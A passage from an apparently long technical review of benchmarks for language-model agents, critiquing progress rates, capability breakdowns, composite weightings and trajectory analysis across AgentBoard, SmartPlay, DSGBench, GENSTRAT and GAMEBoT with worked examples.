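| Llama-2-13B | 18.9 / 2.1 | 3.2 / 0 | 35.1 / 0 | 63.5 / 10.8 |

Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B completed similarly few tasks, but Mistral made noticeably more progress. The difference is clearer in the text adventures, where neither Claude 2 nor CodeLlama-13B completed any tasks, but Claude 2 got a fifth of the way on average while CodeLlama made no progress.

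Ma and colleagues conclude that the progress rate separates models better than the success rate, but the opposite is true for web shopping. GPT-4 finished more than three times as many shopping tasks as Llama-2-13B, but their progress rates were only 13 points apart. Even a poor choice of product apparently earns most of the credit. Web shopping and the two tool tasks contribute 14.2 of Llama-2-13B's 18.9 points of average progress, so its average mostly reflects three of the nine tasks.

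The two measures can also rank models differently. On AgentBoard's household tasks, GPT-4 had a higher progress rate than AgentLM-70B (65.5 against 58.4), but AgentLM-70B finished more tasks (50.7% against 43.3%). AgentLM's training data included trajectories from the same household environment. On the tool tasks, CodeLlama-34B often failed to issue the final "finish" action, which lowered its success rate but not its progress rate.

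### Valid actions and harder tasks

AgentBoard also reports grounding accuracy, the percentage of a model's actions that the environment accepts as valid. GPT-4 averaged 85.6% over the nine tasks, and Llama-2-13B averaged 58.3%.

Valid actions aren't necessarily useful. Vicuna-13B's grounding accuracy was 68.7%, above text-davinci-003's 58.9%, but its progress rate was much lower (23.1 against 37.2). In the science experiments, where an invalid action mostly just wastes a step, only 22.8% of GPT-4's actions were valid, but its progress rate was 78.8.

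Ma and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard by the number of subgoals or conditions. GPT-4's success rate fell from 65.6% on easy tasks to 34.4% on hard ones, while its progress rate fell from 79.2 to 62.7.

Some of this drop would occur even if every subgoal in the hard tasks were as easy as those in the easy ones. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching each subgoal once it has reached the one before. It finishes 73% of tasks with three subgoals but only 39% of tasks with nine. Its average progress falls less, from 81% to 61%. A lower score on long tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that a model plans worse on them.

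### One household, four success rates

AgentBench, AgentGym and AgentBoard all include ALFWorld, so their results for OpenAI's models should be roughly comparable. They differ greatly.

| Benchmark | Model | Household tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | GPT-4 | 78.0% |
| AgentGym | GPT-4-Turbo | 67.5% |
| AgentBoard | GPT-4 | 43.3% |
| AgentBench-FC | GPT-4o | 28.3% |

The model versions and task samples differ, but the prompts may matter more. AgentBench and AgentGym prompt the model to write a thought before each action, AgentBoard prompts it for the action alone, and AgentBench-FC requires a function call. The table can't separate these causes, but it shows why a success rate on one benchmark poorly predicts the result on another, even for the same kind of chore.

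### Ten tasks, two agents

Suppose agent A gets 80% of the way through each of ten tasks but finishes none, while agent B finishes four of them and makes no progress on the other six.

| Agent | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% |

Which agent is better depends on what an unfinished task is worth. If a finished task is worth 1 and a task that is 80% done is worth v, agent A's work is worth 10v and agent B's is worth 4, so agent A is better if v is above 0.4. For a draft report that a person can complete, v may well be above 0.4, but for an online purchase that stops just before payment, it is close to 0.

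Partial progress is also useful to developers. Agent A may fail every time for the same reason, such as a missing final command, and fixing that fault could raise its success rate from 0% to 100%, while Agent B may need much more work. A benchmark should therefore report both success rate and partial progress, as AgentBoard does.

### When partial credit misleads

Many tasks can be completed in several ways. If a clean mug is already beside the sink, a sensible agent takes it without opening the cupboard or washing anything, but a checklist based on the longer route would give it little credit until the end. AgentBoard avoids this problem by editing out alternative routes, so it can't reward an agent for finding a better one. In its tool queries, a correct answer counts only if the model got it from the database. This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it also means the score partly measures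 whether the model followed the expected method.

Giving every subgoal equal credit also ignores differences in difficulty. Opening the fridge and washing the egg are each worth 0.25, although almost any agent can open a fridge. A model can therefore get half the points by completing only the easier half of the subgoals in each task.

Scoring a state by comparing it directly with the goal can reward a move that leaves the agent further from the goal. Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, is one of AgentBoard's planning tasks. Suppose the goal is to have block A on B and B on C, and the score is the share of these two conditions that hold. With all three blocks on the table, the score is 0 and the agent needs two moves, B onto C and then A onto B. If it puts A on B first, the score rises to 0.5, but the agent then needs three more moves, because it must take A off again before it can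 move B.

Irreversible errors are a more serious problem for AgentBoard's progress score, which takes the maximum over all states so far and therefore never falls. This is fair to an agent that temporarily undoes something to continue. But an agent that takes a mug from the cupboard, washes it and then smashes it keeps its 0.75, even though it can no longer finish the task. A success rate doesn't show the damage either, because an agent that smashes the mug and one that never finds it both get 0. Benchmarks could report the progress that remains at the end alongside the maximum, and list any damage separately.

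### Judged subgoals and repeated trials

Labelling states by hand takes a lot of work, and every environment needs its own program to detect them. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) replaces these programs with a language model. Each subgoal is written as a short note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A judge model reads the record of the conversation and decides whether the agent achieved the subgoal. The judge runs several times on each note, and the majority verdict is used. Progress is the share of subgoals achieved.

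The agents help a simulated user with tasks such as airline bookings and reminders. The user behaves either as an expert, who gives clear and complete information, or as a non-expert, who doesn't. Chong and colleagues run each airline task 20 times, take the agent's best progress on each task, and average these over the tasks. An agent that reaches 25%, 50% and 100% in three trials of a task gets 100% by this measure, although its average is 58%.

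The best result from many trials overstates how well an agent usually performs. An agent with a 20% chance of success per trial has a 98.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 trials. On the easy airline tasks with expert users, Mistral Large and GPT-4.1 both had a best progress of 1.00, but their averages were 0.65 and 0.95 respectively.

The two models differ more clearly in consistency. Chong and colleagues also ran the easy tasks with the airline benchmark's original scoring method, which doesn't use the judged notes. Both models solved every task at least once in 20 trials. The chance of solving a task in four trials out of four, a more useful measure for someone booking a flight, was 60% for GPT-4.1 and 16% for Mistral Large.

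Chong and colleagues add two measures of speed. If p(t) is the progress after t turns of conversation, they are

AUC = ∫ p(t) dt, from t = 0 to the maximum number of turns

progress per turn = p(T) / T

In the second formula, T is the number of turns the agent took to reach its final progress. AUC, the area under the progress curve, rewards early progress, while progress per turn ignores the order in which an agent reaches its subgoals. In one reminder task, GPT-5 and Mistral Nemo both had a progress per turn of 0.20, but GPT-5's AUC was 0.61 and Mistral Nemo's was 0.88. Mistral Nemo used its tools immediately and asked questions afterwards, whereas GPT-5 asked first.

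AUC penalises an agent for asking first, though asking does little harm when the task is to search for a reminder and may be much better when the task is to cancel a flight. The calculation also assumes that an agent can't undo a completed milestone, so it doesn't solve the smashed-mug problem. ToolSandbox, the benchmark that the reminder tasks come from, also has "minefields", or events that must not happen, but Chong and colleagues use only its milestones.

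The judge introduces its own errors. GPT-4.1 is the judge, the simulated user and one of the tested agents. Repeating the judgement reveals random disagreement but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

### Progress when someone else is playing

Aquawar is the only task in these benchmarks that pits the model against an opponent. The airline customer replies to the agent but wants the booking to succeed. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a model can anticipate a rival, hide its plans or recognise a bluff.

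Adding an opponent would also make the progress rate less reliable. In the single-agent kitchen, a model holding the dirty mug only has to wash it and put it on the desk. If another agent is heading for the same sink, the distance to the goal depends on what that agent does next. Similarly, a chess player who has captured three pieces has reached three plausible subgoals but may still be checkmated on the next move.

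## Breaking a score into abilities

A progress rate shows how far a model got with a task, but not which ability it lacked. An agent that never finds a mug may have planned badly, forgotten which cupboards it had opened or misread the goal. Several benchmarks therefore report separate scores for individual abilities.

Researchers have built these scores in different ways. SmartPlay and AgentBoard label each game or task with the abilities it seems to need and use the labels to combine a model's results. DSGBench records statistics during play, such as the share of resources spent, and assigns them to abilities. GENSTRAT, which generates new card games, measures properties of the games and estimates how each model's strength changes with them. MAgIC's seven measures are closest to DSGBench's, because they mostly count particular events in particular games.

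### SmartPlay's nine abilities

Wu and colleagues list nine abilities: understanding long texts, reasoning, following instructions, planning, generalisation, understanding odds, learning from interactions, handling mistakes, and spatial reasoning. They grade how much of each ability a game demands on a scale of three or four degrees. For planning, degree 1 means fewer than five steps, degree 2 means five or more, and degree 3 means several objectives at once. For odds, degree 1 means no randomness and degree 3 means randomness is the core of the game.

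The table shows the degrees for three of the abilities, followed by four models' scores from 2023 as fractions of the human score. In Messenger, the player carries a message to a goal while avoiding enemies. In Crafter, the player gathers food and materials and makes tools to survive.

| Game | Planning | Odds | Spatial | GPT-4 (June 2023) | text-davinci-003 | Claude | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
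| Two-armed bandit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Messenger, level 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Crafter | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Minecraft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The human result is a rough baseline because it comes from three people who knew the games very well and played Crafter, Minecraft and the Tower of Hanoi once each. Some of them also co-wrote the paper.

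A model's score for an ability is a weighted average of its game scores s_g, with the degrees d_g as weights:

capability score = Σ_g (d_g × s_g) / Σ_g d_g

GPT-4's weighted sum for planning is 1.00 + 0.91 + 3 × 0.83 + 2 × 0.93 + 3 × 0.26 + 0.61 = 7.65. Dividing by the sum of the degrees, 11, gives a planning score of 0.70. The same calculation gives GPT-4 a score of 0.78 for understanding odds, and text-davinci-003 scores of 0.41 for planning and 0.52 for understanding odds.

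The lowest degree is 1 rather than 0, so every game counts towards every ability. 30% of the spatial reasoning score comes from the bandit, rock-paper-scissors and the Tower of Hanoi, which Wu and colleagues mark as needing no spatial reasoning. Subtracting 1 from every degree would fix this. It would lower GPT-4's spatial score from 0.70 to 0.60 and reduce text-davinci-003's lead over Llama-2-13B from 0.10 to 0.01.

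Counting every game also makes a model's capability scores look similar. GPT-4's results range from 0.26 to 1.00 over the six games, but its nine capability scores range only from 0.65 to 0.78. Reasoning and planning have the same degree in all six games, so every model gets the same score for both. Even if their degrees differed, six game results couldn't determine nine separate abilities.

Crafter has the top degree for seven of the nine abilities. A model that does badly at Crafter loses points on all seven, and it's impossible to tell from the scores which ability was the problem. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4 is weaker at learning from interactions, handling mistakes and spatial reasoning. Crafter has more weight than any other game in the first two scores, so the finding may reflect little more than GPT-4's poor performance at Crafter.

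Minecraft is rated as requiring the highest degree of spatial reasoning, yet GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B both scored 0.61 on it. Wu and colleagues conclude that 3D spatial reasoning was equally hard for all the models. But the models had 200 steps to find a type of landscape, such as a forest, and they often walked north and then south again. If a model can find a forest by wandering, the score may reflect luck more than spatial reasoning.

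### Do games with the same label rank models alike?

If a label identifies a real ability, two games that depend heavily on that ability should rank models in a similar order. SmartPlay assigns both its bandit game and rock-paper-scissors the highest degree for understanding odds. The two games' rankings of the eight models with published scores have a correlation of 0.48. Text-davinci-003 ranks first in one game and fifth in the other.

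Scores on both games correlate more strongly (0.66 in each case) with scores on the Tower of Hanoi, which involves no chance. Eight models are too few to establish that 0.66 is really higher than 0.48, but these results don't support the label.

AgentBoard's labels are easier to check. Ma and colleagues grade their nine tasks for six sub-skills: memory, planning, world modelling, self-reflection, grounding (producing valid actions) and spatial navigation. The memory and planning grades are based on counts. A task gets 1 for memory if a model can finish it within 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 2 if it needs up to 4,000, and 3 if it needs more. The planning grade depends on the average number of subgoals, with cutoffs at three and five. The published task statistics match both sets of grades.

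The grounding grades are less well supported. They are based on how strict a task's action format is, but AgentBoard also records the share of actions that are valid. If the grades are right, that share should be lower in tasks with higher grades.

| Grounding grade | Tasks | Valid actions, GPT-4 | Valid actions, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | Text adventures | 100% | 99.5% |
| 2 | Household chores, grid world | 80–83% | 9–37% |
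| 3 (hardest) | Planning puzzles, two web tasks, two tool tasks | 93–99% | 57–87% |
| 3 (hardest) | Science experiments | 23% | 9% |

Both models did better in five of the six "hardest" tasks than in the two with the middle grade, probably because an action can be invalid for reasons other than its format, such as when a model tries to take an object that isn't there. The measured share of valid actions is a better guide to grounding than a grade given in advance.

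GPT-4 came first on all six sub-skills, so for anyone choosing the best model in that comparison, the breakdown didn't change the answer.

### DSGBench: statistics from play

DSGBench divides decision-making into five dimensions. Tang and colleagues take them from psychological theories, including the distinction between slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2") and fast, intuitive thinking ("System 1"). Each dimension has its own games and statistics.

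| Dimension | Games | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | StarCraft II, Civilization, Diplomacy, Stratego | Resource use, supply use, technologies researched, cities founded and others |
| Real-time decision-making | StarCraft II, Street Fighter III | Actions per minute and others |
| Social reasoning | Diplomacy, Werewolf | One statistic per game |
| Team collaboration | Diplomacy, Werewolf | Two statistics per game |
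| Adaptive learning | StarCraft II, Civilization, Street Fighter III, Stratego | Win rate and the share of attempted actions that succeed |

The statistics have different units, so Tang and colleagues first put them on a common scale. They average a statistic over a model's runs, subtract its theoretical minimum and divide by the distance between the minimum and the maximum. They then combine the results:

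S = Σ_i W_i × β_i × Σ_j w_j × (R_j − min_j) / (max_j − min_j)

Here R_j is the average of statistic j, w_j is its weight within a dimension, and W_i is the weight of dimension i in the overall score. The factor β_i, between 0 and 1, adjusts for how strongly a scenario tests dimension i.

Suppose an agent in StarCraft II spends 80% of the resources it collects and uses 74% of its supply, the limit on how many units it can have. If its planning score were the average of only these two statistics, it would be 77.

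Percentages have an obvious minimum and maximum, but resources collected per minute don't. An agent that collects 1,500 a minute gets 50 if the maximum is 3,000 and 75 if it is 2,000. Scores in different dimensions are therefore hard to compare. GPT-4o got 34 for team collaboration and 55 for planning, but this doesn't show that it is better at planning than at collaboration. Its 34 was the highest team score of the six models.

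The six models played ten matches in each scenario. They all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are history.

| Model | Planning | Real-time | Social | Team | Adaptive | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.9 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 22.5 | 64.2 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 40.5 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.9 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 26.9 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 26.2 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
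| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.5 | 66.4 | 40.8 | 26.3 | 34.4 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 37.0 | 0 | 0 | 17.7 | 10.9 |

Tang and colleagues describe DeepSeek's overall score as significantly lower than those of Gemini and GPT-4o, but it is 0.35 points below GPT-4o's, well within the standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.1. They also see a substantial gap between closed and open models, although DeepSeek beats GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by almost seven points.

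### The leader depends on the weights

The published overall scores match weights of 25% for strategic planning, 15% for team collaboration and 20% for each of the other three dimensions. Other weights would be just as easy to defend.

| Weighting | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 56.2 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| All five equal | 53.6 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| Social reasoning counted twice | 54.7 | 58.1 | 55.1 |

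With equal weights, Gemini's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6. Raising the weight of social reasoning from 20% to about 22%, with the rest split equally among the other four dimensions, is enough to put GPT-4o ahead. If social reasoning counts double, GPT-4o leads clearly and Gemini falls to third.

No weighting is correct for every purpose. Someone who wants an agent to negotiate has good reason to give social reasoning more weight than someone who wants it to manage a warehouse. The five separate scores have an advantage over a single number because they let each person choose their own weights.

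### Does spending resources show planning?

Choosing weights only makes sense if the scores measure what their names suggest. Tang and colleagues measure strategic planning in StarCraft II with four statistics: resources collected, the share of those resources spent, the share of available supply in use, and the share of technologies researched.

A low value on the spending statistic can be a good warning sign. In a sample position from the paper, ten minutes into a game, an agent has 5,390 unspent minerals, uses 23 of its 31 units of supply and has an army of three. The model's written analysis describes this as a strong economy, but the spending statistic would rightly count against the agent, because unspent minerals don't help it win battles.

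High values are much less informative. An agent that puts everything into workers and new bases spends 100% of its resources, even if it is left defenceless against an early attack. A player who uses all their supply can't train another unit until they build more capacity, so a perfect score for supply use can mean that the player didn't plan ahead. Researching every technology isn't obviously good planning either, because an army needs only some of them.

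Of these abilities, adaptive learning has the metrics that match its name least. Tang and colleagues define it as continuous improvement through past experience and feedback, but score it by win rate and the share of successful actions. An agent that wins seven of ten matches without learning anything gets the same win rate as one that loses the first three and wins the rest. Comparing early matches with later ones would measure learning more directly, if the agent could remember the early ones.

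Llama-3.1-8B scored zero in some scenarios because, according to Tang and colleagues, it couldn't follow the instructions and produce valid actions. A zero for social reasoning in such a case isn't evidence about how well the model understands other players, because it never really took part in the game.

A useful check would be whether the planning statistics predict wins against the same opponent. If agents that spend more of their resources don't win more often, that statistic deserves little weight.

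### Estimating profiles from results

Shadarevian and colleagues start from five properties they measured for each of GENSTRAT's 50 games, instead of deciding in advance which ability a game tests. The properties are state space, temporal contingency, opponent dependence, private information and precision. They put each property on a common scale, where 0 is the average across the games and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

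They then rate every model separately on every game. For each model m, they look for the straight-line relationship that best predicts its rating α on game g from the five properties z:

α(m, g) = β_0 + β_1 z_1(g) + … + β_5 z_5(g) + error

The slopes β_1 to β_5 are the model's profile. For example, Gemma 4 31B's slope for private information is 0.19. If one game is a standard deviation above another in private information and equal in everything else, the formula predicts that Gemma's rating will be 0.19 chips higher in the first game. Ratings are relative, so other models' ratings may rise or fall.

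Twelve models and five properties make 60 slopes. Only 11 are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and six of those are for temporal contingency, which measures how much the choice between actions depends on circumstances the player can't yet know. When Shadarevian and colleagues measured opponent dependence in another reasonable way, only eight slopes were significant, none of them for opponent dependence. Most of the apparent differences between the models' profiles could therefore be noise.

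The researchers also looked for common patterns in the ratings without using the five properties. After adjusting for some models' ratings varying more than others', a single factor explains 38% of the variation. The gap between strong and weak models is wider on games that score high on this factor. The factor correlates with temporal contingency (0.73) and state space (0.65). After the researchers removed it, no two models' ratings were significantly correlated.

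This is evidence that the scores don't divide neatly into separate abilities. If several models were especially good at handling private information, for example, their ratings should still have risen and fallen together after the researchers removed the first factor. But 50 games may be too few to detect a weaker pattern.

The models differ in more than overall strength. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that, after subtracting noise, the variation in how particular models do on particular games is about a third as large as the variation in overall strength. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which is far weaker than the rest, the figure is about two thirds, with a plausible range of 14% to 131%. The five properties capture only part of this variation. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, even a flexible curve fitted to all five explains only a third of the differences between games.

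A measured property can also have a misleading name. Shadarevian and colleagues warn that temporal contingency doesn't isolate planning. Their example amounts to guessing how a hidden coin landed. The right guess depends entirely on the coin, so the game gets the maximum temporal contingency score of 1, although it has only one move and requires no planning.

The models' written reasoning gives better evidence about planning. A language model rated the reasoning behind 9,778 moves for planning depth, attention to private information and thinking about the opponent. Deeper planning was associated with better results, and the gain per rating point was 0.93 chips larger in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency than in the others. The corresponding difference for private information was 1.15 chips. Thinking about the opponent showed no such pattern, perhaps because each match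 was a single deal. These correlations don't prove that the reasoning caused the better results, but they suggest that the two game properties are related to the abilities they resemble.

### When a breakdown is worth having

The best argument for a breakdown is that models with the same overall score can suit different jobs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 tie in GENSTRAT's main ranking, but in the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, Fable's rating is +1.22 chips per game and Sonnet's is +0.54. The intervals overlap slightly, from 0.64 to 0.93, so the difference isn't certain. Still, someone with a task like those games has a reason to try Fable first.

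Developers can also use a breakdown to diagnose faults. If a StarCraft agent leaves thousands of minerals unspent, that is a specific fault, and developers can look for its cause in the agent's prompt or training. The raw statistic is more useful here than the planning score, which mixes it with results from three other games.

But each part of a score is based on less data than the whole, so it is less precise. When Ma and colleagues repeated some of AgentBoard's tests, GPT-4's average success rate was 47.8%, with a margin of 5.4 points. On household tasks alone, it was 46.3%, with a margin of 20.3 points. Similarly, in DSGBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo's social reasoning score has a standard deviation of 9.5, compared with 3.0 for its overall score.

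Doubtful labels make this worse, because playing more matches can't correct them. A thousand games of StarCraft would give a very precise figure for the share of resources spent, but that figure still wouldn't measure planning. Results for individual games avoid the problem while the labels remain untested. Someone who wants an agent for negotiations can learn more from its results in Diplomacy, and how they vary by opponent, than from a social reasoning score that combines Diplomacy with Werewolf.

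## Judging single decisions: what trajectory analysis can establish

An ability score, like a win rate, combines many decisions into one number. Finding out which decision lost a game, or whether the winner played well, requires judging individual decisions.

### A winner who plays worse

Consider a dice game with one decision per player. Each player either takes 4 points or rolls a die and scores what it shows. The second player chooses after seeing the first player's score. The higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each.

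Suppose the first player takes 4. The second player then has two options:

| Second player's choice | Wins | Ties | Loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Roll | 33% | 17% | 50% | 0.42 |

Rolling is a mistake, because it lowers the player's average result by 0.08 of a win. The second player rolls anyway, gets a 5 and wins, despite making the only mistake in the game. The loser was right not to roll first, since that would have averaged only 0.36 against good play.

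Playing more games reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. A second player who rolls every time still has more wins than losses after ten games about 22% of the time. Scoring each decision would reveal the mistake in the first game. This requires a reference decision, which is easy to calculate here but very hard in StarCraft II.

### Four practices with one name

Researchers use "trajectory analysis" for at least four practices:

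| Practice | What the researchers do | What a reader learns about a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Keep the log and make it readable | What the model did |
| Sorting | Label each failed run or mistake with a type | How the run ended, or what kind of mistake it was |
| Commentary | Explain what was good or bad about a decision | What the commentator thinks of it |
| Scoring | Compare each decision with a reference decision | Whether it was right, and sometimes what it cost |

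Only scoring produces a step-level measurement, because two people who apply the same reference to the same log should get the same number. Commentators may disagree and have no way to prove each other wrong.

In both versions of their comparison table, Tang and colleagues mark only AgentBoard and their own DSGBench as having decision trajectory analysis. The practices of the eight benchmarks suggest a different grouping.

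| Benchmark | Mark | What it does with single decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | yes | Displays trajectories |
| DSGBench | yes | Displays trajectories and adds commentary |
| AgentBench | no | Sorts endings into five types; scores single steps in web browsing |
| SmartPlay | no | Scores choices against the best action in two games |
| GTBench | no | Sorts mistakes by hand; calculates regret in two games |
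| MAgIC | no | Checks votes and deductions against the players' true roles |
| GameBench | no | Reports results only |
| AgentGym | no | Collects trajectories for training |

Four of the benchmarks marked "no" in Tang and colleagues' table score at least some decisions against a reference, and neither of the two marked "yes" does. Tang and colleagues may have meant only tools for following a whole game, but a reader looking for benchmarks that score decisions would pick the wrong ones from the table.

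### What a log or a label leaves open

AgentBoard lets a researcher read a trajectory step by step, and its progress rate shows when the model reached each subgoal. This helps locate problems, but a stretch without progress could mean either that the model was wasting time or that it was searching sensibly in places that turned out to be empty.

AgentBench's five types of ending are quicker to use because a program can assign them to thousands of runs. The table shows how often each occurred, in percent.

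| Environment | Ended normally | Too many turns | Wrong format | Invalid action | History too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 8.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.7 |
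| Web shopping | 54.9 | 27.8 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |

A run can end normally and still fail. In the operating-system tasks, 75% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%. So in roughly 64% of runs, the model finished normally with a wrong result, and the five types of ending don't distinguish between the possible reasons.

Liu and colleagues identify running out of turns as the main cause of unfinished tasks and take it as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. It may be, but very different runs can end this way. A model that makes one bad query and then fourteen sensible ones gets the same label as one that repeats a single query fifteen times. Some labels also depend on how strict the environment is. In the database environment, one badly formatted reply ends the run, while the same error elsewhere would use up only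 one turn.

AgentBench scores single decisions in web browsing. Its browsing tasks come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing sessions, so each step is compared with what a person did next. In 2023, GPT-4 matched the person's action in 29% of steps. The score can count a different click as wrong even if that click would also have worked.

Another weakness of SmartPlay's reference, the best action given the hidden probabilities, is that the model has no information about those probabilities in the first round. A wrong choice in that round is therefore bad luck rather than poor judgement. A fairer reference would be the best choice given what the model had seen so far. The dice game doesn't have this problem because both players know the odds.

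### DSGBench's commentary

DSGBench's tracking system records a decision's type, the situation in which the model made it, and its effect on the game. It determines the type from the game's programming interface and game-specific rules. The situation includes the model's units and resources and the opponent's recent actions. The system also extracts intermediate goals from the model's written reasoning. All this makes it much easier to find a moment worth examining in a game of 450 or 1,270 rounds.

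Tang and colleagues then use these records to diagnose general limitations of language models. The first is difficulty balancing long-term plans with immediate needs, which they illustrate with three moments from StarCraft II.

| Stage | Recorded actions, in order | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Train a worker, build a supply structure, build a new base, train a worker, build a gas collector | The agent neglected defence |
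| Middle | Train a sentry, build a robotics facility, train an immortal, build a gas collector, research armour | It kept upgrading while the enemy's army grew |
| Late | Build a gateway, build a photon cannon, train a stalker, research armour, expand to a new location | It missed its chance to expand |

The last recorded action in the late example is an expansion, which contradicts the example's own criticism. The suggestions printed with the early example are to build more workers, more supply and possibly new bases, which the agent was already doing, but the analysis that follows faults the agent for not building defences.

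An early base without defences may well have been a mistake, or it could have been a reasonable risk. A researcher could find out by saving the game at that point and continuing it many times against the same built-in opponent, sometimes with the new base and sometimes with a photon cannon (a defensive building). If the agent won clearly more often with the cannon, building it would be a reference decision. DSGBench's adjustable opponents would suit this test.

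Commentary can even conflict with the rules. In a Stratego example, Tang and colleagues criticise an agent for advancing its Miner without considering where the bombs might be, although the Miner is the piece that can safely remove bombs.

### Did Turkey forget?

The third limitation is difficulty "overcoming memory limitations". The evidence is a game of Diplomacy in which a model plays Turkey. In this version, a country earns Welfare Points by having fewer military units than supply centres, which are the territories that support units.

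| Phase | What happened | Turkey's points |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 1901 | After a pact with Austria and friendly talks with Italy and Russia, Turkey disbands a unit | 0 → 1 |
| Winter 1902 | Turkey disbands another unit | 1 → 3 |
| Winter 1903 | Germany urges Turkey to disarm | 3 → 4 |
| Winter 1904 | Nobody negotiates, and the powers build units | not given |
| Autumn 1905 | Turkey still favours disbanding units | 4 → 6 |

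Tang and colleagues argue that Turkey should have reconsidered once the others started to arm, and that it failed to use its memory of 1904.

Turkey may not have made a mistake. Its points rose throughout, countries earn points by disbanding units, and the published record shows no attack on Turkey. To call the decision wrong, one would need to estimate how many points Turkey would have ended with if it had kept its units.

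Even if it was a mistake, forgetting is only one possible cause. Turkey might have remembered the other countries' new units but considered them harmless, or valued the next point more than its safety. Tang and colleagues also mention relying too much on an approach that had worked before.

Two simple controls would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the model in 1905 which countries had built units the year before. If it listed the builds correctly and still disbanded units, memory wouldn't be the problem. They could also replay the decision with a summary of those builds in the prompt. If the summary changed the decision, the memory explanation would be much stronger. Without either control, the case is a reasonable source of hypotheses. The text around it is suitably cautious in places, but the heading and the main paper present the memory problem as a finding.

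### GAMEBoT checks the steps before a move

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of commentary. It splits each decision into two or three smaller questions whose correct answers a program can compute from the game state. The model must answer these questions in a fixed format before it chooses its move. The table lists the questions for all eight games, with GPT-4o's scores in the same order (1 is perfect).

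| Game | Questions before each move | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Can you take a corner? Where can you wedge a piece between two of the opponent's secure edge pieces? | 0.87, 0.02 |
| Pong | Which way is the ball moving? Where will it reach your side? | 0.95, 0.89 |
| Surround | What is in the four cells next to you? Which moves are possible? Do they lead to at least ten free cells? | 0.77, 0.76, 0.10 |
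| Checkers | Which moves give you a king? Which moves lose a piece for nothing? | 0.53, 0.01 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Can you complete a line? Can your opponent? | 0.66, 0.55 |
| Connect-4 | Can you complete a line? Can your opponent? | 0.25, 0.10 |
| Texas hold'em | How likely are your private cards to win, according to a list in the prompt? What is your best hand? | 0.95, 0.75 |
| Negotiation | What is the opponent's latest offer worth to you? What is your own offer worth? | 0.42, 0.46 |

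The score for a question is either plain accuracy or F1. Lin and colleagues use F1 when one answer is much more common than the others, since a model that always answered "no" could otherwise look good. The step score for a game is the average over its T questions:

I = (1/T) × Σ_t I_t

(In Surround, the published averages count the first two questions as one.) The outcome score divides the total reward R_j by the highest possible reward M_j, summed over all matches:

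O = Σ_j R_j / Σ_j M_j

In most of the games, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

The 17 models all date from 2024 or earlier. Each pair played 20 matches per game, with each model moving first in half of them. All the models also played against a random player. The prompts included the rules and advice from human strategy guides.

| Player | Average outcome score | Average step score |
|---|---|---|
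| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Random | −0.40 | none |

Across the 17 models, the two averages have a correlation of 0.92. Lin and colleagues conclude that the step scores predict the results well and help to explain them. The scores clearly predict the results, but they may not explain them, since better models may simply do better on both. The correlation is also much weaker in some games, such as Texas hold'em, where it is 0.32.

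In Othello, GPT-4o noticed most chances to take a corner but almost never identified a wedge. The wedge question requires a model to find the edge pieces, decide which of them are secure and check that the square between them is a legal move. No model scored above 0.05 on it. The question may be hard or its wording may be unclear, and testing people on it would help to show which.

### When good steps lose and bad steps win

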